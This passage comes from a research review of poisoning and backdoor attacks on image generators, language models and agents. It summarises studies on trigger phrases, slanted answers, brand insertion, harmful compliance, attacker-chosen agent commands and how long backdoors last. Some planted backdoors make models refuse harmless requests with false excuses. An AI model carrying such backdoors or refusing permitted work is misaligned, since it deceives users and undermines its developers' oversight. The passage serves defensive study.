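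Other recent attacks do not need a poisoned dataset. In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) edit the model's weights directly, so that any prompt with a certain meaning activates the backdoor. In *Customization under Fire*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) hide harmful behaviour in LoRAs, small files of weight changes that users download and add to a generator. Checking a dataset would not protect someone who downloads such a file. Both papers report success rates at or near 100%. Fendley and colleagues would class both attacks as model poisoning.

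### Pairs that include a control image

Some generators take a picture as well as a prompt. ControlNet, an add-on that Jang and colleagues used to redraw logos in different styles, uses an outline or a depth map to set the layout of the new image. Each training example pairs a control image and a caption with a finished picture. In principle, an attacker could put a small mark in some control images and pair them with finished pictures of the attacker's choice. The mark could then act as a visual trigger, because ControlNet users supply a picture. A search for suspicious words would miss it, and so would a CLIP comparison of the caption with the finished picture. Software usually computes outlines and depth maps from the finished picture, so a developer can check them by computing them again and looking for differences.

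### How realistic the poison rates are

An outsider could not poison 25% or more of a web-scale dataset, but that rate can be realistic in a small shared set, depending on the attacker's role. The publisher of a set can alter every picture, so even the 100% rate for hidden logos is practical. Persuading people to choose that set over others is harder. If they mix it with an equal number of clean pictures, the poison rate falls to 50%, and the logo becomes less common.

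A contributor to someone else's collection has less influence. In the Pokémon test, poison rates of 5–15% work out to about 44 to 149 poisoned pictures alongside 842 clean ones. One person could make that many, but a curator might ask why so many new pictures came from the same source. In a set of 60,000, the same number of poisoned pictures would produce only an occasional copy.

Wang and colleagues suggest that their attacker could also get pictures into a large dataset by buying expired domains and changing the captions, but someone who buys a domain cannot change them. SilentBadDiffusion needs a specific phrase in each caption, so it is better suited to datasets in which the attacker supplies both the pictures and the captions.

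Many people fine-tune image generators. Chen, Li and colleagues cite a report that Civitai trained 868,069 LoRAs in a month. That figure does not show how many were trained on a stranger's dataset instead of the user's own pictures, which is the number that matters here.

### Further training and later models

Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned a model with BadT2I's corner-image backdoor for another 10,000 steps on ordinary pairs, and it still reproduced the corner image closely when it received the trigger. Ordinary captions almost never contain the trigger, so the new data did little to change the model's response to it. When the researchers put the trigger at the start of some clean captions, where it had been during the attack, the backdoor quickly disappeared. Putting it at random positions weakened the backdoor more slowly. A developer who can identify the trigger can therefore remove the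 backdoor with little extra training.

This result comes from an attack in which the attacker controlled training, so it does not establish how long a backdoor planted through poisoned data alone would last. A hidden logo might fade faster, since each clean picture would train the model to leave it out. Jang and colleagues did not test further training on clean data, but they fine-tuned a second model on unfiltered images from the poisoned one, and it also produced the logo. In four trials, the share of images with the logo fell from 51% to 43%, 48% to 41%, 43% to 35%, and 18% to 7%. People who share generated pictures as training data could therefore pass the logo on without having seen the original set.

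## Poisoned instructions and preferences in language-model fine-tuning

Developers usually turn a raw language model into an assistant by fine-tuning it first on pairs of instructions and responses, and then on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Attackers can poison either kind of pair. As with shared image sets, the datasets are often small enough for a few hundred poisoned pairs to affect the model's behavior.

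### Where instruction pairs come from

During instruction tuning, the model learns to predict each response one token at a time. The loss for a pair is:

L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the instruction, yₜ is token t of the response, and P is the probability the model assigns to this token given the instruction and the earlier tokens. The model has already learned grammar and many facts from raw text, so it mainly has to learn how to respond, which takes little data. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers had obtained good results with about 10,000 conversations. A small amount of bad data can therefore teach the model a bad habit.

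Developers want these datasets to cover many kinds of task, and they often rely on outsiders for the data. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) gives several examples. The developers of Google's FLAN-PaLM combined more than a thousand public datasets, OpenAI collected prompts that customers typed into its website, and the academic collection Super-NaturalInstructions encouraged anyone to submit data. Some volunteer projects let contributors sign up anonymously. An attacker could add pairs to such a collection or publish a new one.

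Other developers have a language model write the pairs. Alpaca, for example, is a set of 52,000 pairs from an OpenAI model. Anyone who downloads such a set still has to trust whoever published it.

### One phrase across many tasks

Wan and colleagues tested whether poisoning a few tasks would affect tasks the attacker had never touched. They used a film character's name as the trigger and tried to make a model treat any text that mentioned it as positive. They trained models on ten datasets, five for classifying sentiment and five for detecting abusive language, and put poisoned examples in five of the ten. They then tested the models on negative texts from 13 other datasets, with the name inserted.

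After training on 100 dirty-label examples (mostly negative texts labeled "positive"), a three-billion-parameter model classified 92.8% of the negative test texts as positive. With clean-label examples, the rate was 55.6% for 100 examples and 77.6% for 400. The training set contained about 5,000 examples, so 100 poisoned examples made up about 2% of it.

To choose their examples, the researchers reasoned from a very simple classifier that gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. Training this classifier on a text with a "positive" label raises the trigger's weight by an amount proportional to:

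c / (1 + eˢ)

Here c is the number of times the trigger appears in the text, and s is its total score, which is high for positive texts. The increase is largest when the text repeats the trigger and looks negative. An attacker making dirty-label poison can relabel hostile texts, but clean-label poison requires positive texts that a model mistakes for negative ones, such as grudging praise, and these have less effect.

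Choosing examples this way mainly helped the effect spread to abuse detection. With 100 dirty-label examples, randomly chosen ones did better than carefully chosen ones on new sentiment datasets (84% against 69%) but much worse on new abuse-detection datasets (38% against 71%). Both figures for the carefully chosen examples are well below the headline result of 92.8%, which is therefore probably towards the top of the range. Wan and colleagues also report some variation between training runs.

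The goal of a second experiment was to make the model fail at every task whenever the trigger appeared. The experiment used 756 training tasks and 119 unseen ones, and the poisoned examples gave the trigger phrase as the answer. On unseen tasks, the poisoned model's outputs averaged two characters, compared with 27 for a clean model.

The attack was much stronger when the poisoned examples were spread over many tasks. With 756 poisoned examples in two tasks, inserting the trigger lowered the model's average score by 10.6 points, only slightly more than the 8.1-point drop for a clean model. With the same number of examples in 36 tasks, the drop was 43 to 46 points. Someone who controls one dataset in a large collection may therefore have much less influence than someone who can contribute to dozens.

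The model learned its ordinary tasks faster than it learned the poison, so stopping training early is a partial defence. Stopping after two passes through the data instead of ten cut the success rate of the 100 dirty-label examples from 92.8% to 21.4%, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.5 percentage points. A developer who doesn't know whether the data contains poison may not want to accept that loss of accuracy.

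### Brand mentions and needless refusals

Users will soon complain if a model answers every question about a film character with only two characters of text. Shu and colleagues looked for changes that users would be less likely to notice. In one attack, the model worked a brand name into its answers. In the other, it declined harmless requests and gave a plausible reason. For example, when asked how to repair an air conditioner, it said it didn't have access to the user's unit.

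AutoPoison uses a second language model to write the poisoned answers. The attacker takes an ordinary instruction, adds a request to mention a brand, and sends both to the second model. The poisoned pair is the original instruction, without the added request, and the resulting answer. Shu and colleagues call these pairs clean-label because the answer is fluent and responds to the instruction, although an answer that refuses a harmless request fits this description less well.

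The researchers fine-tuned three versions of OPT, an open model from Meta, with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They used 52,000 pairs and poison rates from 1% to 10%, then tested the models on about 15,000 human-written instructions from a separate dataset. Brand mentions became more common as the poison rate rose. AutoPoison had more effect than inserting the brand at a random point in each answer, probably because the model could learn to mention it naturally.

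The poisoned models wrote about as fluently as the clean one. Shu and colleagues also report no loss of general knowledge, but that evidence is weak. They tested the 1.3-billion-parameter model on MMLU, an exam with four choices per question, and it scored 25.4% both before and after the brand attack. Random guessing would score 25%, so a loss of knowledge could hardly have lowered the score.

Invented brands were easier to promote than real ones. As with rare words in image captions, there is little genuine data about an invented brand to counteract the poison.

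### A slant on one topic

*Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that changes a model's behaviour only on a topic the attacker chooses, whereas AutoPoison affects answers on every subject. When that topic comes up, the model answers as if the user had added an extra instruction, such as a request to be subtly negative about a politician. The extra instruction is "virtual" because nobody types it.

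The method for making poisoned pairs is almost the same as AutoPoison's, except that every instruction concerns the chosen topic. The topic acts as the trigger, so ordinary users activate the attack by asking about it.

Yan and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on poisoned versions of the Alpaca dataset. They asked each resulting model 200 new questions about Joe Biden and used ChatGPT to judge the tone of the answers. A model fine-tuned on clean data gave no negative answers. With 26 poisoned pairs in the training data (0.05%), 26% of the answers were negative, and with 52 pairs (0.1%), 40% were. Ten times as many pairs raised the figure only to 44.5%, and with 200 questions that difference could be chance. The researchers suggest that the effect levels off because some questions ask for plain facts or a list of achievements, which leave little room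 for criticism.

The table shows the share of negative answers on all three topics they tested, with a poison rate of 1% for both attacks.

| Topic | Clean model | Clean model, told to be negative | AutoPoison | Virtual prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 11% | 10.5% | 44.5% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 21% | 34.5% | 72% |
| Abortion | 10% | 25.5% | 22% | 32% |

Poisoning slanted the answers more than asking the clean model to be negative did, probably because this small model was not very good at following such requests. The comparison with AutoPoison is less informative because its 520 poisoned pairs covered random subjects, so few of them can have mentioned the tested topic.

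OpenAI was the easiest target and abortion was the hardest. Yan and colleagues think this is because the model had been trained on a great deal of text about abortion and little about OpenAI. This explanation fits the results for invented brands.

Poisoning the model lowered GPT-4's average quality rating for its answers about Biden from 7.3 to 5.3 on a scale of 1 to 10, but barely changed the rating for its general answers. The poisoned training pairs were also of lower quality than normal ones, and a filter that scored pairs for quality removed most of them. People might not notice the slant so easily, since the researchers who read the answers found the bias hard to identify without checking other sources.

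The same method can change computer code. A model fine-tuned on data containing 520 poisoned pairs added a harmless extra line to 39.6% of its Python programs and 3% of its Java programs. The attack had no effect below a poison rate of about 0.5%, ten times the lowest rate that worked in the Biden attack. A line of code unrelated to the request is probably harder to learn than a change of tone.

Telling the poisoned model to avoid bias had almost no effect on its answers. This instruction worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Yan and colleagues poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. It reduced that model's negative answers from 29% to 12%, still far above the clean model's 0.5%.

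### Attacks on newer models

These experiments used models from 2023 or earlier. More recently, *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3. In this attack, the trigger is a type of task. For example, the poisoned model inserts the attacker's content when a user asks for a poem but behaves normally on other requests.

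The researchers fine-tuned each model on 1,000 clean pairs from 20 ordinary tasks and ten poisoned pairs from the target task. Each poisoned answer contained a year, an animal, a place or a person's name. They gave the model 500 new inputs for the task and counted the outputs that contained the attacker's content. In some versions of the attack, the content was always the same word, and in others it could be anything in a category, such as any country in Central America. They also varied how many times each poisoned answer mentioned the content.

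The paper's abstract reports that 11 of the 12 models exceeded a 70% success rate. That result is for the best of 16 versions of the attack on the easiest of three tasks, writing a poem from a title. The average success rate over all versions and models was 38.8% for poems, and 22.0% and 12.3% for two kinds of story. The averages are a better guide to what an attacker could expect without testing the attack first. But many developers fine-tune public models, so an attacker could test several versions on a copy.

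| Content of the poisoned answers | One mention | Five mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same word | 26.0% | 57.7% |
| Any member of a category | 21.1% | 50.4% |

The table gives average success rates for poems. Repeating the content roughly doubled the rate, because each poisoned pair then trained the model on the same content several times. Repetition presumably also makes the poisoned pairs easier to spot.

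Two features of the design make the attack look stronger than it might be elsewhere. The poison rate was 1%, but the training data contained no clean examples of the target task, so the attacker supplied every poem. Clean poems in the dataset would probably weaken the effect. The success rate also includes any outputs that would have contained the target word without poisoning. One target word was "birds", which is not unusual in a poem.

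The models learned to insert years in general, not only those in the poisoned answers. The ten poisoned pairs with years contained seven different ones, but the models went on to use 39 on average, 82% of which were not in the poisoned data. A defender who searched the training data for one suspicious year would therefore miss most of what the model later produced. With people's names, a much larger and less orderly category, the success rate was only 12.7%, compared with 77.9% for years.

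Longer answers were harder to poison. When each poisoned poem mentioned a fixed word once, the average success rate fell from 33.7% for poems of about 100 words to 11.4% for poems of about 1,000. Sun and colleagues argue that the extra text dilutes the poison. In a test on one model with a year as the target, the success rate for long poems rose from 13% to 46% when the year always appeared near the start, and to 32% when it always appeared near the end. Since both positions helped, consistency seems to matter at least as much as dilution. Consistency also made Nightshade's altered pictures more effective.

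The victim's training method made an even larger difference. Most of the tests used LoRA, which trains only a small set of weight changes. In a comparison on three models, the average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA but only 4.7% when the researchers updated all the weights. They think that full fine-tuning spreads the poison's influence too thinly. The learning rate, or step size, may also explain the gap, because it was only a tenth as large in full fine-tuning. When Wan and colleagues cut the learning rate by the same factor for a single model, their attack's success rate fell from 92.8% to 29.9%. The comparison therefore does not establish that full fine-tuning is safer in itself.

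Sun and colleagues also tested a simpler change to training. The loss normally covers only the response, as in the formula at the start of this section, but they included the instruction's tokens as well. Average attack success on three models fell from 38.6% to 17.7%, although the benefit varied, with success falling from 37% to 4% on one model and only from 34% to 26% on another.

Standard tests would not reveal the attack. Scores on three general benchmarks changed by one percentage point on average. The attacker's content appeared in about 0.5% of answers to other tasks, averaged across models, but the rate was above 1% for Llama 3.1 and Mistral.

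Backdoors with explicit triggers still work on recent models. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, poisoned Alpaca with four kinds of trigger, including a rare word and a particular sentence structure, to make models abusive or unhelpful. On Qwen3-8B, success rates ranged from 36% to 88.5%, and the sentence structure worked best. But they poisoned 20% of the pairs, or about 10,400, which is 200 times as many as Yan and colleagues needed to slant answers about Biden. In the worst case, the share of ordinary instructions that the model handled properly fell from 90% to 58%, which a developer would probably have noticed.

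Kim and Lee mainly wanted to test a defence in which the developer plants several backdoors, each of which makes the model produce gibberish, and then trains the model to answer normally when those triggers appear. This also disabled the attacker's backdoors, apparently because the model had come to handle all the triggers in a similar way. Attacks designed to make the models abusive then succeeded less than 1% of the time. The defence also reduced ordinary performance somewhat. Qwen3-8B handled 77–81% of normal instructions properly afterwards, compared with 90% for a model never trained on poisoned data.

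### Preference pairs

After instruction tuning, developers train the model on people's choices between pairs of answers. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a separate reward model to give each answer a score, r. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ( r(A) − r(B) )

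Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. If A scores one point more than B, the probability that A is preferred is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible by minimising −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) ). The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, leaves out the separate reward model. It uses the language model's own probabilities as a score, and its loss for one pair is −log σ(m), where:

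m = β × [ log( π(A)/π₀(A) ) − log( π(B)/π₀(B) ) ]

A is the preferred answer and B the rejected one. π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this stage, and β controls how far the model may move from that copy. The margin, m, is positive if training has made A more likely relative to B.

Suppose a user asks whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat. Answer A advises asking an expert, and answer B guesses that it is fine. At the start of training, the model is identical to its copy, so m = 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. The slope of the loss with respect to m is −0.5, so training reduces the loss by raising m, which makes the careful answer more likely relative to the guess.

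An attacker can swap the labels without writing any part of either answer. The loss then becomes −log σ(−m), which is still 0.69 at the start but now has a slope of +0.5. Training lowers m by the same amount as it would have raised it, so the model moves towards the guess.

A swapped pair can also have more influence than an honest one. Suppose the model has already learned the right preference and m has reached 2. The honest pair now has a slope of only −0.12, because the model has little left to learn from it, while the swapped pair has a slope of +0.88. The swapped pair's effect on m is therefore about seven times as large, and in the wrong direction.

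Swapping a few labels at random would still do little harm. If 5% of the labels on a comparison are wrong, the loss is smallest when σ(m) = 0.95, so the model continues to prefer the careful answer. The attacker would need to swap more than half of the labels to reverse the preference. An attacker can avoid this problem by adding a trigger phrase to the prompts of the swapped pairs. Those pairs may then be a small part of the dataset but make up all the examples with that phrase.

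### What poisoned preferences can do

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used triggers in this way to test 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained most of the models with DPO and assumed that the attacker could change only the preference data. Developers often do not know the full history of this data because it may come from hired annotators or another company's language model.

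In one attack, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers to make a model less helpful, honest or truthful, or worse at following instructions, when the trigger appeared. They poisoned 5% of UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores each answer on these four qualities. They prioritized pairs in which one answer was better on the targeted quality but the two were similar overall, so a reviewer might not object to the swapped labels.

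The other attack made models mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration. The researchers left the preference labels unchanged, used a language model to work the chosen subject into the preferred answer, then added the trigger to the prompt. They poisoned HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. The poison rate was 3%, following *Best-of-Venom* (2024), an earlier study of poisoned preference data by Baumgärtner and colleagues.

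Fu and colleagues measured success by subtracting the clean model's rate of mentions from the poisoned model's rate when the trigger was present. This corrects for models that would have mentioned Tesla anyway. Averaged over the four subjects, success ranged from 0.7% for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9% for Qwen-1.5-14B. The median was about 21%, and only five of the 22 models exceeded 50%.

The chosen subject mattered as much as the model. Given the trigger, the poisoned Llama-2-7B mentioned Trump 96 percentage points more often than the clean model did, but Tesla only four points more often. The Tesla attack stayed below 15% on 18 models, and the four exceptions were all versions of Qwen. A developer who tested a model with only one subject could easily misjudge the effect of the attack with others.

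Without the trigger, most poisoned models mentioned the subjects about as often as clean ones did, but Llama-2-13B's rate of mentioning Starbucks differed from the clean model's by 16 percentage points.

Fu and colleagues describe the relationship between poison rate and effect as log-linear. If so, each doubling of the poison adds about the same amount to the effect, and the first few poisoned pairs matter most. The results for virtual prompt injection fit this pattern only at first. Doubling the pairs from 26 to 52 added 14 percentage points, but the next tenfold increase added fewer than five. Presumably, a model eventually does what the attacker wants wherever it can, so more poison makes no difference.

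The poisoned models also responded to some triggers that were not in the training data. A developer who blocks the original phrase may therefore leave others that still work.

Rando and Tramèr (2024) showed that poisoned human feedback can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The newest models tested in PoisonBench date from 2024, so its results are weak evidence of how today's leading assistants would respond to any of these attacks.

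### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Wan and colleagues warned in 2023 that larger models were more vulnerable to poisoning, and Fendley and colleagues repeat the finding in their review. It came from the attack that made negative texts seem positive, in which a model with three billion parameters made more than twice as many mistakes as one with 770 million. In the attack on every task, however, the trigger lowered the smallest model's average score by 36.9 points and the largest model's by only 25.0.

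Later studies also had mixed results. The table shows average success rates, for model families with several sizes, of PoisonBench's attack on what models mention and PoisonForge's attack on poems. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Study | Model family | Average success by size |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Qwen-2.5 | 0.5: 8%, 1.5: 29%, 3: 16%, 7: 31%, 14: 78%, 32: 54% |
| Fu and colleagues | Llama-2 | 7: 67%, 13: 12% |
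| Fu and colleagues | OLMo | 1: 10%, 7: 15% |
| Fu and colleagues | Gemma-2 | 2: 11%, 9: 9% |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen-2 | 3: 30%, 7: 37%, 14: 52%, 32: 48% |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen-3 | 4: 34%, 8: 47% |
| Sun and colleagues | Gemma-2 | 2: 38%, 9: 36% |

Sun and colleagues found no significant relationship between model size and attack success across their 864 tests. Within the Qwen families, larger models were generally more vulnerable up to 14 billion parameters, but this pattern did not hold for Gemma or Llama.

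The type of attack may explain part of the disagreement. Larger models learn patterns from fewer examples, which helps an attacker whose poison looks like a sensible pattern, such as a favourable tone or a brand that fits the answer. Shu and colleagues found that larger models mentioned the brand more often. When the poison is arbitrary, like the extra line of code, a larger model may be better at ignoring it as noise. Yan and colleagues suggest this is why their code attack worked less well on a model with 13 billion parameters than on one with seven billion, while the attack on tone hardly changed. This doesn't explain why the larger version of Llama-2 was much harder to make mention the chosen subjects, so size doesn't reliably predict how safe a model is.

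### False descriptions of pictures

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, also learn from instruction pairs, with an image as part of the input. In *Shadowcast* (2024), Xu and colleagues poisoned these pairs with a technique similar to Nightshade's. They took an accurately described picture of one person and altered it to resemble a second person to the model. After training, the model gave the first person's name when shown an ordinary photograph of the second. They also used the method to spread misleading claims, such as that junk food is healthy. The attack changes the model itself, so the model gives false descriptions of unaltered pictures, whereas adversarial mislabelling needs a new altered picture for every false caption.

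## How many poisoned examples are needed, and how long the effect lasts

A few hundred poisoned pairs can affect fine-tuning, but they would be a tiny share of the text used in pretraining, the earlier stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token of raw text. Researchers generally assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of that text, which would make the largest models impractical to attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They found that the number of poisoned examples predicted an attack's success much better than their share of the training data did.

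### 250 documents at four model sizes

Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for dividing computing power between model size and data. The largest model therefore trained on about 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and twice their usual amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and trained each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

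The poison consisted of whole documents, not pairs. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. Anthropic says the team chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining, without first turning the model into an assistant.

The researchers detected gibberish by its perplexity:

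perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, and P is the probability that a language model assigns to token yₜ given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 50 means the tokens were about as hard to predict as a random choice among 50 options. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if adding the trigger to 300 test prompts raised the average perplexity by more than 50.

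The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but did not work reliably at any size with 100. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up about 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The effect varied somewhat with model size. In Anthropic's charts, 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 on the smallest model and by 400 or more on the others, so the larger models were no harder to poison. With 500 documents, the final increase was between about 355 and 460 at all four sizes. In each run, the backdoor appeared after roughly 100 to 250 poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came between them.

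### A fixed count against a fixed rate

Suppose a dataset grows twentyfold, from 12 billion tokens to 240 billion. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table shows how many documents an attacker would need under three assumptions. The last row uses the poisoning rate from most of the tests in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024).

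| What the attacker needs | 12 billion tokens | 240 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed count of 250 documents | 250 | 250 |
| A fixed rate of 0.0035% | 250 | 5,000 |
| A fixed rate of 0.1% | about 7,100 | about 143,000 |

If the number of poisoned examples is fixed, their share of the dataset falls to 0.000175% as the dataset grows, but the attacker's work stays the same. A larger dataset may even help the attacker, since its builders probably collect text from more places where an outsider can publish.

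The number of poisoned documents needed stays about the same as models and datasets grow, probably because ordinary text never contains the trigger, so the attacker wrote every example of what follows it. In the formula p = a/(a + b) from the first section, clean documents add to b only if they show the same input with a different output. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which makes up for the extra clean text. That can't be the whole explanation, because the number also stayed about the same when they changed the amount of text and kept the model the same size.

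The same reasoning explains why Nightshade, which targets ordinary words, needs more poisoned images as the number of genuine ones grows. The near-constant count is therefore probably specific to backdoors with rare triggers and may not apply to attacks on common topics.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They resumed the training of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had released copies from many stages of its training, and added documents that made this switch. At poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, success again depended on how many poisoned documents the model had processed. The model needed somewhat more of them when they arrived close together. Souly and colleagues suspect that learning the behaviour requires a certain number of separate weight updates on poisoned data.

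### The fine-tuning experiment with pairs

Souly and colleagues then poisoned instruction–response pairs. They fine-tuned Meta's assistant model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. They varied the number of harmless pairs from 1,000 to 100,000 and, separately, the number of poisoned pairs. For every poisoned pair, they included one clean pair in which the model refused a harmful request. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each fine-tuned model complied with harmful requests.

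A hundredfold increase in harmless pairs barely changed the number of poisoned pairs needed. The researchers summarised the results with a fitted equation:

S = 0.86 × n^(−0.86ᵏ)

According to an equation that Souly and colleagues fitted to their results, an 80% attack success rate requires about 30 poisoned pairs in a training set of 1,000 pairs and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The poisoned share therefore falls from about 3% to about 0.03%. The researchers warn that small changes to the data or the fitting method can produce a different equation, so it shouldn't be taken as a general law.

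The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. When the attack trained the model to switch its answer to German, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned pairs, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 pairs. That range is 5–9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05–0.09% of the largest. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more poisoned pairs than Llama to learn to comply with harmful requests. The researchers could not determine why, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its service.

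The number of poisoned pairs needed is nearly constant only while the training method stays the same. When the researchers raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate sixteenfold, the number needed to exceed 80% fell from 90 to 20. The design of the Llama test may also have favoured a constant number. The pairs whose number increased a hundredfold were all harmless requests, so they gave the model no extra training in refusing harmful ones. A dataset with many more refusals might have weakened the poison's effect more.

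PoisonBench's log-linear relationship with the poison rate doesn't contradict these results, because studies that keep the dataset the same size cannot separate the number of poisoned examples from the poison rate. The evidence about model size is mixed. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023), a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fully learned a backdoor at a 3% poison rate on an emotion dataset. The 13- and 30-billion-parameter models needed at least 5% and 10% of the same dataset to achieve similar results, so the number of poisoned examples needed rose with model size in this case.

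### Limits of the near-constant count

No one appears to have published a repeat of the pretraining test on a model with more than 13 billion parameters. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern continues in larger models, or for behaviours such as writing insecure code or ignoring safety rules, which earlier researchers found harder to plant than gibberish.

Both studies are also limited by how much text they used per parameter. Zhang and colleagues trained their largest model, with seven billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens, which they estimate is about 5% of a full run for OLMo, the open model they copied. A full run would use about two trillion tokens, or nearly 300 per parameter. Souly and colleagues used at most 40 per parameter, and reached that only with their two smallest models. If clean text slowly weakens a backdoor, a longer run could weaken it further.

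The experiment also assumes that all 250 documents get into the training data. Graf and colleagues estimate that text planted in website comments has a 0.13% chance of inclusion, so an attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in. They give a range of 100,000 to a million pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting. Anthropic argues that access to the data was always a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents. An attacker with one page guaranteed to be included could make it longer, which suggests that the number of poisoned tokens may matter as well as the number of documents.

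### Whether the effect is permanent

Some backdoors survive a developer's normal training, but experiments show that this kind of poisoning is not always permanent. How long it lasts depends a lot on whether the later data trains the model to do the opposite of what the attacker wanted.

Souly and colleagues poisoned copies of Pythia until the switch to German worked almost every time, then trained them on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rate declined slowly, and how slowly depended on how they had distributed the poisoned examples. They compared only three distributions and do not claim to know which makes the effect last longest.

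Clean fine-tuning had a larger effect. When they put all the poisoned pairs at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 harmless pairs. As a form of safety training, they also fine-tuned the German-switching models on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these pairs were enough to bring the attack's success rate below 30% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 brought it close to zero on Pythia. So few pairs were probably enough because this training directly opposed the attacker's behaviour. Zhai and colleagues' backdoor for image generators likewise disappeared quickly only when clean captions contained the trigger.

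These tests did not include the 72 models that produced gibberish, so they do not establish how long a backdoor from 250 documents lasts. Zhang and colleagues provide the closest evidence. They pretrained OLMo models with 600 million to seven billion parameters on text that contained 0.1% poison, then turned them into assistants with clean instruction pairs and preference pairs. They tested four attacks:

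- **Gibberish after a trigger** survived, affecting up to 100% of the model's responses.
- **Repeating the user's prompt after a trigger**, which could expose private instructions, also survived in most models.
- **False beliefs**, such as a preference for one brand of printer, survived without any trigger. The measure was whether the model gave the attacker's preferred answer a higher probability than the alternative, so it does not show how often users would read that answer.
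- **Complying with harmful requests after a trigger** did not measurably survive.

Safety training includes many examples of refusing harmful requests but presumably none about gibberish, so this pattern fits the idea that opposing data removes a backdoor. The removal may have been incomplete, because the trigger still made the models' answers to harmful requests incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a more capable model might have learned to give a useful answer.

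The gibberish attack also survived at a poison rate of 0.001%, but did not clearly survive at 0.0001%. In a dataset of 100 billion tokens, those rates correspond to 1 million and 100,000 poisoned tokens. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used contained 420,000 tokens, which is between those two amounts, so a backdoor of that size might or might not last. Every model was trained on the same amount of text, so this experiment cannot show whether survival depends on the number of poisoned tokens or on their share of the data.

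Zhang and colleagues' harmful-request attack failed, which they contrast with the backdoors in Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents* (2024). *Sleeper Agents* found that safety training did not remove the backdoors, but these had been planted after pretraining by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data.

### A harder behaviour after full training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which a backdoor makes an agent run a command of the attacker's choice. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to work as agents that issue commands on a user's computer. After pretraining on poisoned text, every model went through clean instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers software could check.

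At a poison rate of 0.1%, or about 500,000 short documents, the backdoor survived all three stages. When the trigger was ordinary text that might already be on the victim's computer, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the largest model, 51.9% with the middle one and 13.1% with the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string, the attack succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts, even with the largest model. Later training made little difference to the 92.7% figure, which was 92.0% after instruction tuning.

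These rates count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. In a single attempt, the largest model produced it 50.9% of the time with the ordinary trigger and 1.8% of the time with the rare string. Both rates are still serious for an agent that people use many times a day. Models without poison never produced the command.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the kind of document affected how well the poisoning survived clean training. Documents that stated the attacker's rule as a fact worked much better than imitation conversations, perhaps because clean training teaches a model how to respond without correcting the claims it has learned. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it directly.

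The attack mostly failed with fewer documents. The table gives success rates for the rare string after all the training, again with 32 attempts per prompt.

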